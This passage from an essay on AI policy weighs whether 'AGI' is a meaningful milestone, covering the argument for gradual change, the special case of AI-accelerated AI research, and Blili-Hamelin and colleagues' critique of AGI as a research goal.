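Events since then mostly support them. Brockman's announcement did not trigger any contract clause or law, and hospitals and schools did not need to know about it. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that AGI will bring "a single transformative step change" and think a series of changes may be more likely.

The argument is weakest when a developer uses AI to improve AI. The developer can use a new model in its own laboratory straight away, without finding customers or waiting for other companies to reorganise. A particular level of research ability could therefore have large effects quickly, which is why developers' safety policies have thresholds for it. But those thresholds are much narrower than AGI, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept them and still reject AGI as a milestone.

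In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for researchers. One trap they describe is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing and so never argue about what they should be building. Another is the presumption that AGI is a neutral technical goal, although deciding which human abilities matter is partly a question of values. They also warn of "generality debt", in which researchers say a system will be general and so put off hard questions about what it is for and how to test it.

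"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several different ones, and involve more people in choosing them. An AI that detects a certain cancer from a scan has a clear purpose, and doctors can say what would count as success. But a long list of specific goals could miss that one model can now do a very wide range of tasks. The same system can prove theorems, reprogram a keyboard and annotate poems, and someone has to plan for what happens when it improves at all of them at once.

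A rough shared definition of AGI is useful for broad planning. A government can think about taxes, schools and unemployment in a world where AI does most desk work better than people, without deciding which model will be the first AGI. But a law that bans a system or a contract that transfers billions of dollars needs a precise definition, and "AGI" is too vague for either.
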